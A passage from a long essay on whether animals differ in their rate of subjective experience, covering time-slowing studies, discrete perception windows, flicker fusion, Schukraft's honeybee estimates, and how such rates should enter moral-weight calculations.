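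Arstila argues that sharper vision alone would make the world seem to rush, not slow down. If the eyes delivered more images per second and thought stayed the same, a person would be overwhelmed, as in an action film with too many cuts. He also notes that the limit of roughly 50 milliseconds on following a flicker belongs to an early stage of vision, while slower processes such as recognising words have limits of about 200 milliseconds. Slow motion in an accident affects experience as a whole, so there was little reason to look for it in the early stage. Stetson and colleagues had defended their test by arguing that the limit lies in the brain, since cells in a cat's retina can follow flicker at 95 to 120 Hz. This is consistent with Arstila's argument, because the early stages of vision include parts of the brain.

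Buckley (2014), in *Slow time perception can be learned*, says that Arstila and the philosopher Ian Phillips both favour faster processing over sharper senses or denser memories as the explanation for slow time. Drawing on high-risk outdoor sports, Buckley argues that people can learn to experience slow time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the experience requires surprise.

The best argument for the theory is that the memory account leaves the faster thoughts unexplained. If a person had an ordinary number of thoughts and merely remembered the skid as longer, her thinking should seem to have been slow. She might also have invented some of the thoughts afterwards, but Arstila argues that such wholesale invention is unlikely, and that people sometimes acted on these thoughts and survived because of them. That is reasonable, but the surveys include only survivors, so they miss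 people who thought just as fast, did the wrong thing and died. Scientific American's *Why Time ‘Slows’ When You’re in Danger* reports a poll about 280 such experiences, in which about 87% believed that the slowing was real and happened at the time. This is weak evidence, because a rich enough memory would presumably produce the same belief.

The tower experiment didn't measure the speed of thought, and Arstila bases his hypothesis on research into noradrenaline, not on an experiment of his own. Having volunteers solve simple problems during a fall would test it more directly than having them read a flickering number. Whether faster thought would make pain worse is a separate question that psychology alone can't settle.

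### How fast time passes and how long it lasts

Someone who says that time slowed down may be judging how long something lasted or how fast time seemed to pass. Arstila distinguishes the two, and regards estimates of duration as at best an indirect measure of the feeling he wants to explain. Droit-Volet and Wearden (2016), in *Passage of Time Judgments Are Not Duration Judgments*, collected both kinds of judgment in daily life. They gave smartphones to 14 students and 13 people aged about 70. When the phone sounded an alert, eight times a day for five days, participants estimated the length of some short sounds, produced sounds of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds by holding down a finger, and rated how fast time was passing compared with the clock, from "much slower" to "much faster".

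Time seemed to pass faster when people were happy and slower when they were sad. Neither mood predicted their estimates of duration, and the estimates did not predict how fast time seemed to pass. People who overestimated how long sounds lasted also produced sounds that were too short, as one would expect if both tasks used the same internal clock, so the duration tasks were not just noisy. Similarly, depressed patients often say that time drags, yet they judge durations about as well as healthy people.

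Judgments of how long something lasted and how fast time passed are sometimes related. The sounds lasted less than two seconds, while a person's sense of how fast an afternoon is passing may depend on much longer stretches. In *How does it feel?*, Bratzke and Hansen (2023) asked people about their own reaction times in a number task, and the two judgments largely agreed: harder problems seemed to take longer, and time seemed to pass more slowly during them. *Cognitive effects on experienced duration and speed of time* also found the judgments well correlated, although task difficulty affected them in different ways. In *Dissociating passage and duration of time experiences*, people watching a field of moving stars based their sense of passage mostly on how fast and dense the stars were, and their estimates of duration mostly on the real duration. The link between the two judgments is therefore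 loose and varies with the task, so a 36% longer estimate on the tower is poor evidence that the fall felt slow.

### Why neither judgment compares species

Even a perfect measure of either judgment would not give r for a flycatcher. An animal can't report a passage judgment, and Droit-Volet and Wearden think that only humans make them. Animals can judge durations, and an experimenter can train a bird to peck a key ten seconds after a light comes on. But the bird will peck after about ten seconds whatever its rate of experience.

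The standard model of an internal clock shows why. A pacemaker emits pulses, the brain counts them, and experience teaches the animal how many pulses go with a given length of time. Suppose a human's clock emits 10 pulses a second and a flycatcher's, with r = 2.4, emits 24. After ten seconds the human has counted 100 and the bird 240. Each divides by its own usual rate:

human: 100 / 10 = 10 seconds

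flycatcher: 240 / 24 = 10 seconds

The ratio r cancels out, so an animal's judgments of duration reflect only departures from its own normal rate. If a fright sped up the bird's clock by 36%, the bird would count about 326 pulses in ten seconds and judge that 13.6 seconds had passed. A human whose clock sped up by the same percentage would make the same error. The experiments with towers, oddballs and reaching hands measure departures of this kind.

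Feelings of slowness have the same limitation. Arstila's theory implies this, because it explains them by a comparison with what is normal for the person. He cites a patient whose movements Parkinson's disease had made unusually slow, but who said they seemed normal to him unless he looked at a clock. If someone can fail to notice that his own movements have slowed, a bird that has been fast all its life has no reason to find the world slow.

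The experiments can still help indirectly by identifying the variables that Mogensen proposes to compare across species. But his remedy needs an additional assumption. Doubling the speed of a person's thought may make the world seem slow to her because she is used to thinking at half that speed. A species that always thinks twice as fast as humans is used to its own speed. Concluding that it has twice as much experience per second requires assuming that the speed of thought itself matters, and not just the change from normal that made the person notice it.

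## The line-offset experiment: discrete moments or continuous experience

Judgments of duration can't give r for a species, because each animal judges by its own normal rate. Counting moments of experience would avoid this problem. If a bird lived through 24 moments while a human lived through 10, r would be 2.4 however fast or slow time seemed to either of them. This method requires that experience come in moments, as von Baer assumed, and that we know how long a moment lasts. Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, argue from a visual experiment that experience does come in moments, each lasting up to 450 milliseconds.

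### A stream of lines

The display begins with one vertical line, shown in the middle of a screen for 20 milliseconds. A pair of lines then appears, one on each side of where the first line was, followed by another pair slightly further out, and so on for up to 18 pairs. The viewer sees two streams moving apart rather than separate lines, and the later lines hide the central one completely.

Each line has an upper and a lower half. In some displays, one line has an offset, meaning its lower half sits slightly to the left or right of its upper half. If only the central line is offset, the whole stream appears offset, although every visible line is straight. The viewer watches one of the two streams and presses a button to report whether the offset is to the left or the right.

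Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues first adjusted the size of the offset until each person reported a single offset correctly about 75% of the time. They then added an opposite offset to a later line and counted how often the answer matched the central line's offset. A score of about 50% means neither offset dominates, and about 25% means the person is reporting the later one.

In the first experiment, the second offset came 290, 450 or 570 milliseconds after the central line. The ten participants scored around 50% at the two shorter delays and around 25% at the longest. The experimenters then explained the display to the participants and asked them to report the central offset and ignore the other. At 290 milliseconds nobody could do it, and at 450 about half could. People therefore seem unable to separate two offsets that are close enough in time, and the limit differs from person to person.

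A score of 50% could mean that the two offsets cancel and the line looks straight. It could also mean that viewers see one offset on some trials and the other on the rest, as Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026) point out in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*. In either case viewers don't see both offsets on a single trial, so the argument for windows doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

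### Fixed and sliding windows

The second experiment used three offsets. The first was in the central line, the second came at 330 milliseconds in the opposite direction, and the third at 490 milliseconds in the same direction as the first.

Suppose the brain combines any two offsets that fall within a sliding window of time. The first and second offsets are 330 milliseconds apart and do combine, so the window must be at least that wide. The second and third are only 160 milliseconds apart, so they would have to combine as well.

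If the windows are fixed, the first opens when the stream begins and closes after about 450 milliseconds, and then the next one opens. The offsets at 0 and 330 milliseconds fall in the first window and cancel, while the one at 490 falls in the second, where nothing cancels it.

The results matched the prediction of fixed windows. People could report the third offset, but when asked for the first they scored close to 50%, and the third offset slightly biased their answers. The result comes from nine people. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues tested eleven but excluded two who, in simpler displays, seemed to combine offsets 490 milliseconds apart but not those 330 milliseconds apart.

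A third experiment, with eight people, shows this more clearly. The central line was straight, and the only two offsets, in opposite directions, came at 330 and 490 milliseconds. People could report each offset. When the same people saw opposite offsets at 50 and 210 milliseconds, they could not report them separately. The gap was 160 milliseconds in both cases, so a sliding window would have to produce the same result in both.

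In a fourth experiment, the stream lasted 830 milliseconds and could contain three offsets before the 450-millisecond mark and three after it. The offsets within each group cancelled one another, but three offsets on one side of the mark did not cancel a single offset on the other. A second window therefore seems to work much like the first.

The first window opens when the stream appears, so the timing of the windows depends on what a person is looking at. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues leave open when windows start in ordinary life, where things don't all appear at once, as when a person walks down a street. The figure of about two windows a second is therefore extrapolated from a display that lasts less than a second.

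### How long is a moment?

*All in Good Time* (Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig, 2020) reviews this and other evidence that later events can change how people see earlier ones. It proposes a two-stage theory in which unconscious processing runs continuously but its results become conscious only at certain moments. In a 2022 letter to the journal *Inference*, Herzog and Doerig put the rate of these moments at two or three a second.

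This seems far too slow, given that people can distinguish events a few milliseconds apart. The theory accounts for this ability by proposing that a conscious percept includes information about time. In another letter to Inference (2022), the psychologist Peter White explains the idea by analogy with space. Just as a percept can represent a line as 30 centimetres long without being that long itself, a single percept can represent one flash as coming 20 milliseconds before another.

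If this is right, flicker fusion frequency has little to do with the number of moments. Herzog and Doerig say that when two bars shown 40 milliseconds apart look simultaneous, the limit is in an unconscious detector. By the same reasoning, the pied flycatcher's 138 Hz would be a limit of its unconscious processing. The bird and a human could both become conscious of something new twice a second, which would make r equal to 1.

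White doesn't accept the theory. He notes that 450 milliseconds was the longest average for any individual, and that the average over all participants was about 370. More importantly, other tasks give windows of different lengths. People can read a word whose letters appear at different times if the whole word arrives within 80 milliseconds. They can combine three corners of a square over 240 milliseconds, and dots that form a letter over 500. The longest known case is about 3,000 milliseconds, and White thinks nobody would propose a frame of consciousness that long. He concludes that perception consists of many processes, each producing its result when it finishes.

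The length of the window also changes within the line task. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2023), in *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration*, added two more offsets that cancelled each other and so should not have changed what people saw. The window got longer, apparently because the brain had more to process. Showing more lines in the same time made little difference to when the window closed, so its length seems to depend on time rather than the number of lines. They also suggest that the window lasts at least about 350 milliseconds. All of these experiments come from one laboratory in Lausanne, and the results would be more convincing if an independent group had repeated them.

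The neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen agrees that perception is discrete but thinks that two percepts a second is too few. In a review of the theory for Inference (2022), he notes that film-makers could cut a film to about ten frames a second, but not much lower, without viewers losing much information. He proposes three stages: an unconscious store, fleeting experiences about ten times a second, and a consolidated version about twice a second that people can remember and report. On this view, a viewer may briefly experience the first offset, but the second overwrites it before she can press the button. Herzog and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out conscious experiences too brief to report.

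This disagreement matters for pain because, if VanRullen is right, many moments of pain could be felt but not reported, and an experiment that relies on reports would count only about a fifth of the moments felt.

### Wheels that turn backwards in daylight

In films, a wagon wheel can seem to turn backwards. If a wheel has eight identical spokes, 45 degrees apart, and turns 40 degrees between frames, each spoke appears 5 degrees short of where the spoke ahead of it was, so the wheel seems to creep backwards. Mogensen cites experiments by Schouten and by Purves and colleagues in which people saw the same illusion in steady light, without a camera. This suggests that the visual system also takes snapshots.

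Kline, Holcombe and Eagleman (2004) tested that explanation by having people watch a rotating drum next to its mirror image. If the brain took snapshots of the whole scene, both drums should have appeared to reverse at the same time. But almost all the reversals affected only one drum.

They proposed that the illusion comes from competition between motion detectors. A regular, repeating pattern also weakly stimulates the detectors for the opposite direction. After a person has watched the drum for a while, the detectors for the true direction respond less, and the others sometimes determine what the person sees. This would explain why the reversals come and go, as they do when people look at an ambiguous figure.

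VanRullen, Reddy and Koch (2005) defended a kind of sampling. They found that the illusion depended on attention and was strongest when the pattern repeated about ten times a second, and they took this as a sign that attention samples moving objects at a regular rate. If attention samples each object separately, the two drums need not reverse together. But separate sampling does not provide a snapshot of everything at once, which is required for counting moments.

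### The alpha rhythm

The alpha rhythm is a wave in the brain's electrical activity that repeats 8 to 12 times a second. One hypothesis is that each cycle is a frame of experience, so two flashes within one cycle merge. Mogensen cites Samaha and Postle (2015), who found that people were worse at telling two flashes apart when their alpha rhythm was slower.

Later results are mixed. Buergers and Noppeney (2022) tested twenty people over several days and found that neither a person's usual alpha frequency nor its momentary changes affected how well they could tell one flash from two. Samaha and Romei (2024) pooled 27 experiments and concluded that faster alpha goes with shorter windows overall. Samaha also co-wrote the original study, and pooling cannot fully correct for unpublished null results. The link probably exists, but it seems too weak for alpha to be the sole limit on what people can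 separate in time.

Even a strong link would not show that experience comes in frames. White points out that the phase of the brain's rhythms when a stimulus arrives explains only about 10 to 20% of the variation in what people perceive. The brain becomes only a little less receptive for part of each cycle, unlike a camera, whose shutter closes between frames.

VanRullen (2016) describes a sensory rhythm at around 10 Hz and an attentional one at around 7 Hz, and adds that rhythms may depend on the sense, the task, the stimulus and the brain region. He therefore rejects the older idea of a single sampling rhythm for all perception.

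Mioni and colleagues (2020) came closest to changing a person's frame rate. According to Mogensen, they passed a weak alternating current through the scalp to speed up or slow down the alpha rhythm, and people judged a sound or light to last longer or shorter than one whose duration they had learned beforehand. Like the frightened bird's miscount, these errors show only that a person's rate has changed from their own normal, so they can't be used to compare species.

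### Steps, gaps and a series

The statement that experience is discrete can mean three things:

- The content of experience changes in steps.
- Experience stops between one step and the next.
- Experience as a whole is a series of moments that one could count.

The line-offset experiment is evidence that experience changes in steps, at least for the visible shape of a moving object. It doesn't follow that there are gaps in experience between the steps. Mogensen compares consciousness to a liquid crystal display, which holds each image until the next one replaces it. An old cinema projector, by contrast, leaves the screen dark between frames.

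Suppose two people's brains process the lines identically and produce a result every 450 milliseconds. One person is conscious of each result for 50 milliseconds and then of nothing until the next, while the other is conscious of it for the full 450. Both can report one direction per window, so they press the same buttons in all four experiments. Herzog and colleagues write of gaps between percepts, but Mogensen is right that their evidence doesn't support such gaps. Discrete percepts affect how bad a pain is only if the gaps are real and a faster rate would fill more of them with pain.

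Brain recordings don't settle the matter either. Menétrey and colleagues recorded the electrical activity of 18 people's brains during the line task. They could detect each offset in activity at the back of the head about 200 milliseconds after it appeared, even when people could not report it separately. A second pattern, nearer the top of the head, lasted several hundred milliseconds and was related to whether people reported the offset correctly. This second pattern could be a delayed percept, but Menétrey and colleagues warn that it may reflect the decision about what to report, and that the timing of a neural pattern need not be the timing of the experience.

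Introspection also gives little help. *New methods for oscillation analyses push new theories of discrete cognition* objects that people do not see a series of still images separated by blanks. This is a good reason to doubt that experience contains noticeable blanks, but a weaker argument against gaps in general, since a person who is conscious of nothing during a gap would not notice it.

The third claim could be false even if experience changes in steps. Each row of an airport departure board changes in steps, but the rows change at different times. Someone could count the changes in one row, but there is no answer to how many boards the passengers saw in an hour. Similarly, human sight, hearing and pain might each update in steps without ever updating together.

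The evidence suggests that experience has no single frame rate. The line task measures one feature of one attended stream, and Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues note that offsets in one stream don't affect the other. The two drums reversed separately, and the windows for words, squares and moving lines all differ. White's 2018 review, *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?*, concludes that the idea of frames is not refuted but that the evidence doesn't consistently support any particular length. None of these experiments tested pain, which is what the formula for moral weight needs to count.

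### Felt time as a number of moments

The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme (2014) offers an account of how moments could make up felt duration. In her view, as Mogensen describes it, experience comes in quanta. Each quantum contains everything a person experiences as happening in the present, and feels one unit of time long. A longer event feels longer because the person experiences it over more quanta and forms a rough impression of how many.

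If a quantum normally lasts 400 milliseconds, a ten-second wait contains 25 quanta. If each quantum shrank to 320 milliseconds, the same wait would contain about 31 and feel like 12.5 ordinary seconds. A species whose quanta always lasted 320 milliseconds would experience 1.25 times as much felt time as a human, so r would be 1.25.

People don't notice individual quanta, so it is odd to say that they have an impression of how many pass. Mogensen suggests keeping only the number of quanta in the account, without the impression. A person could still notice a change of rate indirectly, because faster frames would let her see details that are usually a blur, such as a fly adjusting its course. But this assumes that shorter frames let people see finer detail, which the two-stage theory denies. Someone who combines that theory with Merino-Rajme's could say that the volunteers on the tower had more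 quanta during their fall and still could not read the display.

The effect of processing load is harder to reconcile with the idea that the windows are quanta. If a demanding display lengthens the windows, a second spent watching it contains fewer quanta and should feel shorter. Yet in the goggles experiment, a visibly flickering light seemed to last longer than a steady one, even though it presumably gives the brain more to process. This evidence is only suggestive, because Herbst and colleagues measured judged duration but not the windows.

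The main rival view is that experience is continuous. William James wrote in 1890 that consciousness is "nothing jointed; it flows". Hogendoorn (2021) proposes a similar view, in which the brain represents a stretch of time instead of a single instant, predicts ahead to make up for its own delays, and revises the recent past as new information arrives. This could explain experiments in which later events change how earlier ones are perceived. The second offset could change how the first is perceived even if experience isn't divided into discrete moments. But the account would have to explain why two offsets 160 milliseconds apart combine early in the stream and not later.

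If experience is continuous, it is unclear how many moments a minute contains. Mogensen lists three options: there is no number, there are uncountably many, or there is exactly one, which lasts from when a person wakes until she next loses consciousness. None of these gives a ratio of flycatcher moments to human moments. Continuous experience could still run faster in one species than in another, but researchers would have to measure its speed without counting moments.

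### Counting one person's moments

If experience is a series of discrete moments, there are several ways to count them. The table applies these to one ordinary person, and the last column gives the number of moments in ten minutes of pain.

| What counts as a moment | Length | Moments per second | In ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest line-offset window | 450 ms | 2.2 | 1,333 |
| Average line-offset window | 370 ms | 2.7 | 1,622 |
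| Attentional rhythm, 7 Hz | 143 ms | 7 | 4,200 |
| Alpha rhythm, 10 Hz | 100 ms | 10 | 6,000 |
| Brecher's moment | 56 ms | 18 | 10,800 |
| One cycle at flicker fusion, 60 Hz | 17 ms | 60 | 36,000 |

The highest count is 27 times the lowest, although the person and her pain are the same in every row. Von Baer's figure of six to ten life-moments a second falls near the middle, close to the alpha rhythm.

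Because r is a ratio, the unit cancels out and the absolute number doesn't matter, as long as both sides count the same kind of moment. Dividing the pied flycatcher's flicker fusion frequency of 138 Hz by the human 60 gives 2.3. Dividing the same 138 by the 10 moments a second that the alpha rhythm suggests gives 13.8, and dividing it by 2.2 gives about 62. Comparing about ten moments a second in humans with well over a hundred in flycatchers therefore mixes two units.

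Using only one unit limits the comparisons a researcher can make. Flicker thresholds exist for many species, but on the two-stage theory they don't measure the rate of conscious moments. The line-offset window may come closer to measuring it, but the results come from people, so a researcher would have to train a bird on the task to compare the two species. Even if the bird's flicker threshold were twice as high as a person's, its window might not be half as long, since the two may depend on different parts of the brain.

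The choice of unit can also change how people rank. Participants' windows in the line experiment ranged from 290 to 450 milliseconds, so the person with the shortest would have 1.55 times as many moments of toothache per hour as the person with the longest. A person with a 12 Hz alpha rhythm would have 1.5 times as many as one with an 8 Hz rhythm. But someone with shorter windows need not have a faster alpha rhythm, so one patient could have more moments than another if we count windows and fewer if we count alpha cycles.

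Comparing a brain with a faster copy of itself avoids most of these difficulties. If an emulation ran at a speed factor of 1,000, every rate in the table would be 1,000 times higher per second of clock time, so the ratio would be 1,000 whichever kind of moment one counted. However, the program's own update steps would be another candidate for what counts as a moment.

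## The honeybee: from rate of experience to lifetime moral weight

Nobody has counted a bee's moments of experience, and researchers don't agree on what to count. Jason Schukraft therefore collected many indirect measures of speed in two 2020 reports for Rethink Priorities and looked for animals on which the measures agree. They agreed best for songbirds and honeybees. In the report on subjective time, published that July, he concluded that these animals have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per unit of clock time as humans, so their r would be between 2 and 10.

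If he is right, an hour of a honeybee's pain counts for more than an hour of equally intense human pain, provided the bee feels pain. But a worker bee lives only a few weeks, so its whole life may still count for very little.

### Evidence that bees and songbirds are fast

Part of the evidence comes from the nervous system. Signals arrive sooner when neurons are close together. Among vertebrates, songbirds and parrots have the most tightly packed neurons. A grey parrot has about as many neurons as an owl monkey in a brain half the size, and a honeybee has almost a million in less than a cubic millimetre.

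Besides distance, the time a signal takes to cross from one neuron to the next matters, as do the thickness of the nerve fibres and their insulation, a fatty sheath that bees lack. Human fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second. At the lowest speed, a signal would take 2 milliseconds to cross a millimetre of bee brain and 300 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of human brain. At the highest speed, it would cross the 15 centimetres in 1.25 milliseconds. Short distances also can't be sufficient for fast experience, because then the nematode, whose whole body is a millimetre long, should have some of the fastest experience of any animal.

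The senses provide more evidence. Honeybees have a CFF of about 200 Hz, 3.3 times the human value, and can separate two odours that arrive 6 milliseconds apart. Songbirds are good at seeing flicker, and their hearing resolves time three to five times more finely than ours. The sound wave in a zebra finch's contact call repeats every 1.5 to 2 milliseconds.

The measures agree less well for other animals. Dolphins have some of the most widely spaced neurons of any vertebrate, which should make them slow, but the hearing of the white-beaked dolphin resolves time about ten times more finely than a human's. The dolphin needs this resolution to find prey by echo. The convergence Schukraft finds in songbirds and bees therefore does not extend to dolphins.

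Schukraft thinks behaviour may be the best evidence currently available. Songbirds answer one another's calls using details that people can hear only in slowed-down recordings. Singing is probably conscious, unlike the reflexes that steady a hummingbird in flight, so a songbird may need a faster stream of experience to keep up.

He also gives a reason to doubt this. A fluent listener can follow rapid speech that a learner cannot, but the speaker's lips don't seem to her to move any more slowly. Birds may likewise just be better at processing birdsong. Or the bird's brain may store the sound in fine detail and process it slowly afterward. An experimenter could test this by measuring how soon a bird can reply to details in a call after hearing it.

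There is less behavioural evidence for bees. A honeybee can respond to an odour in as little as 200 milliseconds, compared with 140 for a rat and 500 to 600 for a crab. With r = 10, the bee's 200 milliseconds would contain as much experience as two human seconds, which seems long for a response to a smell. With r = 2, they would contain as much as 0.4 human seconds.

Small animals generally react quickly. The smallest land mammals react about 17 times faster than the largest, and some flies startle within 5 milliseconds, while a person takes 30 to 50 to blink at a puff of air. But small animals also move faster, and More and Donelan found that, relative to movement time, the reaction delays of the largest mammals were only about twice those of the smallest. Schukraft treats reaction times as modest evidence because most measured reactions are probably unconscious.

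He suggests a better test, the attentional blink. When people look for two targets in a rapid stream of images, they usually spot both if the targets are about 100 milliseconds apart or more than 700, but often miss the second if it comes about 300 milliseconds after the first. If a trained bee had the same lapse and r governed its length, the bee would miss the second target most often at a gap of about 150 milliseconds if r = 2 and 30 if r = 10. The test would at least measure attention, which is closer to conscious experience than a retina's response or a startle.

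Without such a test, the range of 2 to 10 is a judgement about how several kinds of evidence fit together. Schukraft considers 10 the highest likely value for any animal, so his range for bees and songbirds runs from moderately fast to the top of the scale.

### Why natural selection might link CFF to experience

In *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?*, Schukraft offers an evolutionary reason why an animal with fast vision might also have fast experience. Fast vision uses energy, so natural selection should favour it only where quick events affect an animal's survival and the animal can respond usefully. Sometimes that response requires a conscious decision. An animal that experiences more in each second then has more subjective time to make it, so it should decide better and leave more offspring.

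On this argument, sharper vision and extra thinking time each make the other more useful, because sharper vision gives an animal more to think about. Selection could therefore favour both together, even if neither trait causes the other.

His example is the golden-mantled ground squirrel, which has a CFF of 120 Hz. When a hawk appears, the squirrel has to judge whether the hawk has seen it, whether it can reach its burrow, and which of several alarm calls to give. Some ground squirrels have an ultrasonic call that predators can't hear. With that many options, the squirrel would benefit from more subjective time before the hawk arrives.

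The tsetse fly has an even higher CFF, about 145 Hz, but most of its behaviour is probably hard-wired. Faster vision can trigger its reflexes sooner, but the fly would gain nothing from extra time to deliberate. Schukraft therefore doesn't take the 145 Hz figure as a sign that the fly's experience runs 2.4 times as fast as ours.

The fly also shows how evolution could have produced all the differences in CFF without any difference in experience. Fruit flies use simple visual rules to decide what to approach and what to avoid, and people's attention can shift towards things they don't consciously see. If unconscious reactions alone make fast vision advantageous, they are enough to explain a high CFF.

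The same doubt applies to the squirrel. Hawks kill squirrels that choose badly or late, so a squirrel whose brain reached the same decision just as quickly without any extra experience would survive equally often. Selection for better decisions is therefore selection for faster experience only if quick, flexible decisions require it, which may be true but is the point in dispute. The argument also implies that similar animals with similar enemies should have similar CFFs, but the American red squirrel, which also has to watch for hawks, has a CFF half as high as the ground squirrel's.

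Bees are hard to place between the squirrel and the fly. They learn quickly, and experimenters can train them to choose between a flickering and a steady light, so they are more flexible than Schukraft supposes tsetse flies are. But this training shows only that rewards can change bees' behaviour, and rewards can also change the behaviour of a simple learning program.

### Schukraft's credences

Schukraft then put numbers on his uncertainty, from which one can calculate the probability that CFF roughly follows the rate of experience. He gives a 45% chance that people's sense of time ever really speeds up or slows down, for example in an accident. If it does, he thinks it 90% likely that species differ in their usual rates. If it doesn't, he still thinks it 55% likely. So

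P(species differ) = 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.405 + 0.3025 ≈ 0.71

He gives a 55% chance that, if species differ, CFF roughly follows the difference under ideal conditions:

P(CFF roughly follows the rate) = 0.71 × 0.55 ≈ 0.39

His 90% confidence interval for this result is 0.33 to 0.45. The remaining 0.61 is a 0.29 chance that species don't differ plus a 0.32 chance that they do but CFF doesn't reflect the difference.

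He uses "differ" to mean that some animals spend at least half of their waking lives experiencing at least twice as fast as some others. His "ideal conditions" are comparisons between mammals or birds that are active by day and rely mainly on vision. Honeybees are neither mammals nor birds, so the 0.39 doesn't apply to them. The case that bees have a fast rate of experience has to rest on the mixture of evidence from their brains, eyes, antennae and behaviour.

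If better experiments than the tower drop proved that people's experience never speeds up, the first input would fall from 0.45 to 0, but the result would fall only to 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30. If they proved that it does speed up, the result would rise to 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.50. Research on frightened people could therefore move the result by about 0.1 either way. The final 0.55, the chance that CFF follows a real difference, has a larger effect, and no experiment so far bears on it directly. Schukraft's interval of 0.33 to 0.45 looks narrow for a number that depends so much on that guess.

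The chance that dividing two CFFs gives r is lower than the 0.39 chance that CFF roughly follows the rate. Schukraft warns that it "would be unwise to unreflectively incorporate CFF values into cost-effectiveness estimates". An animal with twice the CFF may not have twice the rate, and the comparison becomes less reliable the more two animals differ in their bodies, habitats and ancestry. A bee and a human differ about as much as any two animals that a charity is likely to compare.

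### If r is not proportional to CFF

One way to see how much proportionality matters is to let r depend on a power of the CFF ratio:

r = (CFF of the animal / 60)^k

If k = 1, r is proportional to CFF, and the honeybee's 200 Hz gives r = 3.3. If k = 0.5, doubling the CFF raises r by only 41%, and the bee's r is 1.8. If k = 2, its r is 11. Schukraft's range for bees, from 2 to 10, corresponds to k between about 0.6 and 1.9. Even a perfectly accurate CFF would leave that whole range open, because nobody knows k.

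A larger k raises r for fast animals such as the bee but lowers it for slow ones. The leatherback turtle has a CFF of 15 Hz, so its r is 0.5 if k = 0.5, 0.25 if k = 1 and 0.06 if k = 2. At these three values of k, ten minutes of pain in a bee count for 3.7, 13 and 178 times as much as ten minutes in a turtle.

Researchers could in principle estimate k by finding a second measure of the rate and plotting it against CFF. The shortest window over which the brain combines visual signals is about 25 milliseconds in rhesus monkeys and about 40 in humans, and their CFFs are 95 and 60 Hz. Monkeys are therefore about 1.6 times as fast as humans on both measures. This match is encouraging, but both measures concern vision, so it may only show that monkeys have faster visual systems.

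Schukraft's practical advice is correspondingly mild. Measures of timing rank species very differently from the more commonly used neuron counts and brain size, and they don't rank humans first. He thinks this disagreement is a reason to spread money for animals slightly more evenly across species and, other things equal, to look for ways to help songbirds and bees. He does not recommend multiplying the benefits by 2 or by 10.

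### An hour and a lifetime

But if r for a honeybee really is between 2 and 10, its effect depends on whether one considers an hour or a lifetime. A worker bee that emerges in summer usually lives for about six weeks, while one that emerges in autumn can live for about six months because it has to keep the colony going through the winter. The lifespan of leatherback turtles is uncertain, but a common estimate is 50 years.

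The table uses r = 0.25 for the turtle, treats every pain as equally intense, and counts sleep as waking life.

| Animal | Lifespan by the clock | r | An hour of pain counts as | A whole life counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80 years | 1 | 1 hour | 80 years |
| Leatherback turtle | 50 years | 0.25 | 15 minutes | 12.5 years |
| Summer worker bee | 6 weeks | 2 | 2 hours | 12 weeks |
| Summer worker bee | 6 weeks | 10 | 10 hours | 60 weeks |
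| Winter worker bee | 6 months | 2 | 2 hours | 1 year |
| Winter worker bee | 6 months | 10 | 10 hours | 5 years |

The bee ranks first per hour, followed by the human and then the turtle. An hour of the bee's pain counts 8 times as much as an hour of the turtle's at r = 2 and 40 times as much at r = 10. Over a lifetime, the human ranks first, followed by the turtle and then the bee. The turtle's life holds 54 times as much experience as the summer bee's at r = 2 and 11 times as much at r = 10. For the bee to match the turtle over a lifetime, r would have to be about 109, far above anything Schukraft considers likely.

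Which column matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing whether to spare a bee or a turtle an hour of pain needs the hourly figure, because an animal's lifespan is irrelevant to how much an hour of its pain matters. If the choice is which of them to save from an early death, the relevant quantity is how much good experience each would otherwise have had, and even a bee with a very fast rate of experience has at most a few weeks left.

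A beekeeper who improves a hive also helps later generations of bees. Over 50 years, about 435 summer workers could live one after another in the place of a single bee, if the colony never slowed down for winter. Together they would have 100 human years of experience at r = 2 and 500 at r = 10, compared with the turtle's 12.5. So the short life of each bee makes no difference when we assess a reform that lasts for years, and we should multiply the figure in the hourly column by the number of animals alive at any time.

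Rethink Priorities makes a similar distinction. It defines an animal's capacity for welfare as its welfare range times its lifespan, where the welfare range is the gap between the animal's best and worst possible states at a given time, relative to a human's. In its example, a human who lives for 80 years has 80 / (0.5 × 10) = 16 times the capacity of an animal with a welfare range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years. An r of 2 would halve that ratio to 8. But Rethink Priorities thinks total capacity rarely matters in practice, because charities mostly choose between improving animals' lives, preventing animals from being bred, and saving or improving human lives.

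A lifetime total also has to account for changes in the rate with age. Schukraft cites a thesis that measured a CFF of 42 Hz in juvenile cuttlefish and 24 Hz in adults. If CFF determined r, a juvenile would have r = 0.7 and an adult r = 0.4, and multiplying the whole lifespan by either number would give the wrong total. It is also unclear which of the two should count as the species' rate, and reporting only the maximum CFF hides that question.

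### Counting the rate twice

A calculation can include r in at least two places. It can convert the animal's clock time into subjective time or raise the animal's welfare range, but doing both counts r twice.

Suppose an animal has r = 10, its worst pain is a tenth as intense as the worst human pain, and it spends one day in that pain. By the first method, the day counts as ten subjective days at a tenth of the intensity, or 10 × 0.1 = 1 day of the worst human pain. By the second method, the animal's welfare range rises from 0.1 to 1, and one clock day again equals 1 × 1 = 1 day. Someone who applies both methods gets 10 × 1 = 10 days.

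In general, the mistake replaces r with r², so the error is largest for the animals whose rate of experience makes the most difference. The total comes out 10% too high for an animal with r = 1.1, ten times too high for a bee with r = 10, and a quarter of what it should be for a turtle with r = 0.25.

Moral status is a third place where r could mistakenly be included. Schukraft agrees that a faster rate should not raise it, because having more welfare doesn't make a creature's welfare worth more. He doesn't object to including the rate in an animal's lifetime capacity for welfare. This is consistent as long as the lifetime is measured in clock years.

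The simplest rule is to apply r only to duration and leave intensity and status unchanged. Then, if Mogensen is right that felt duration doesn't make a pain worse, we can set r to 1 without recalculating anything else.

### What Rethink Priorities does in practice

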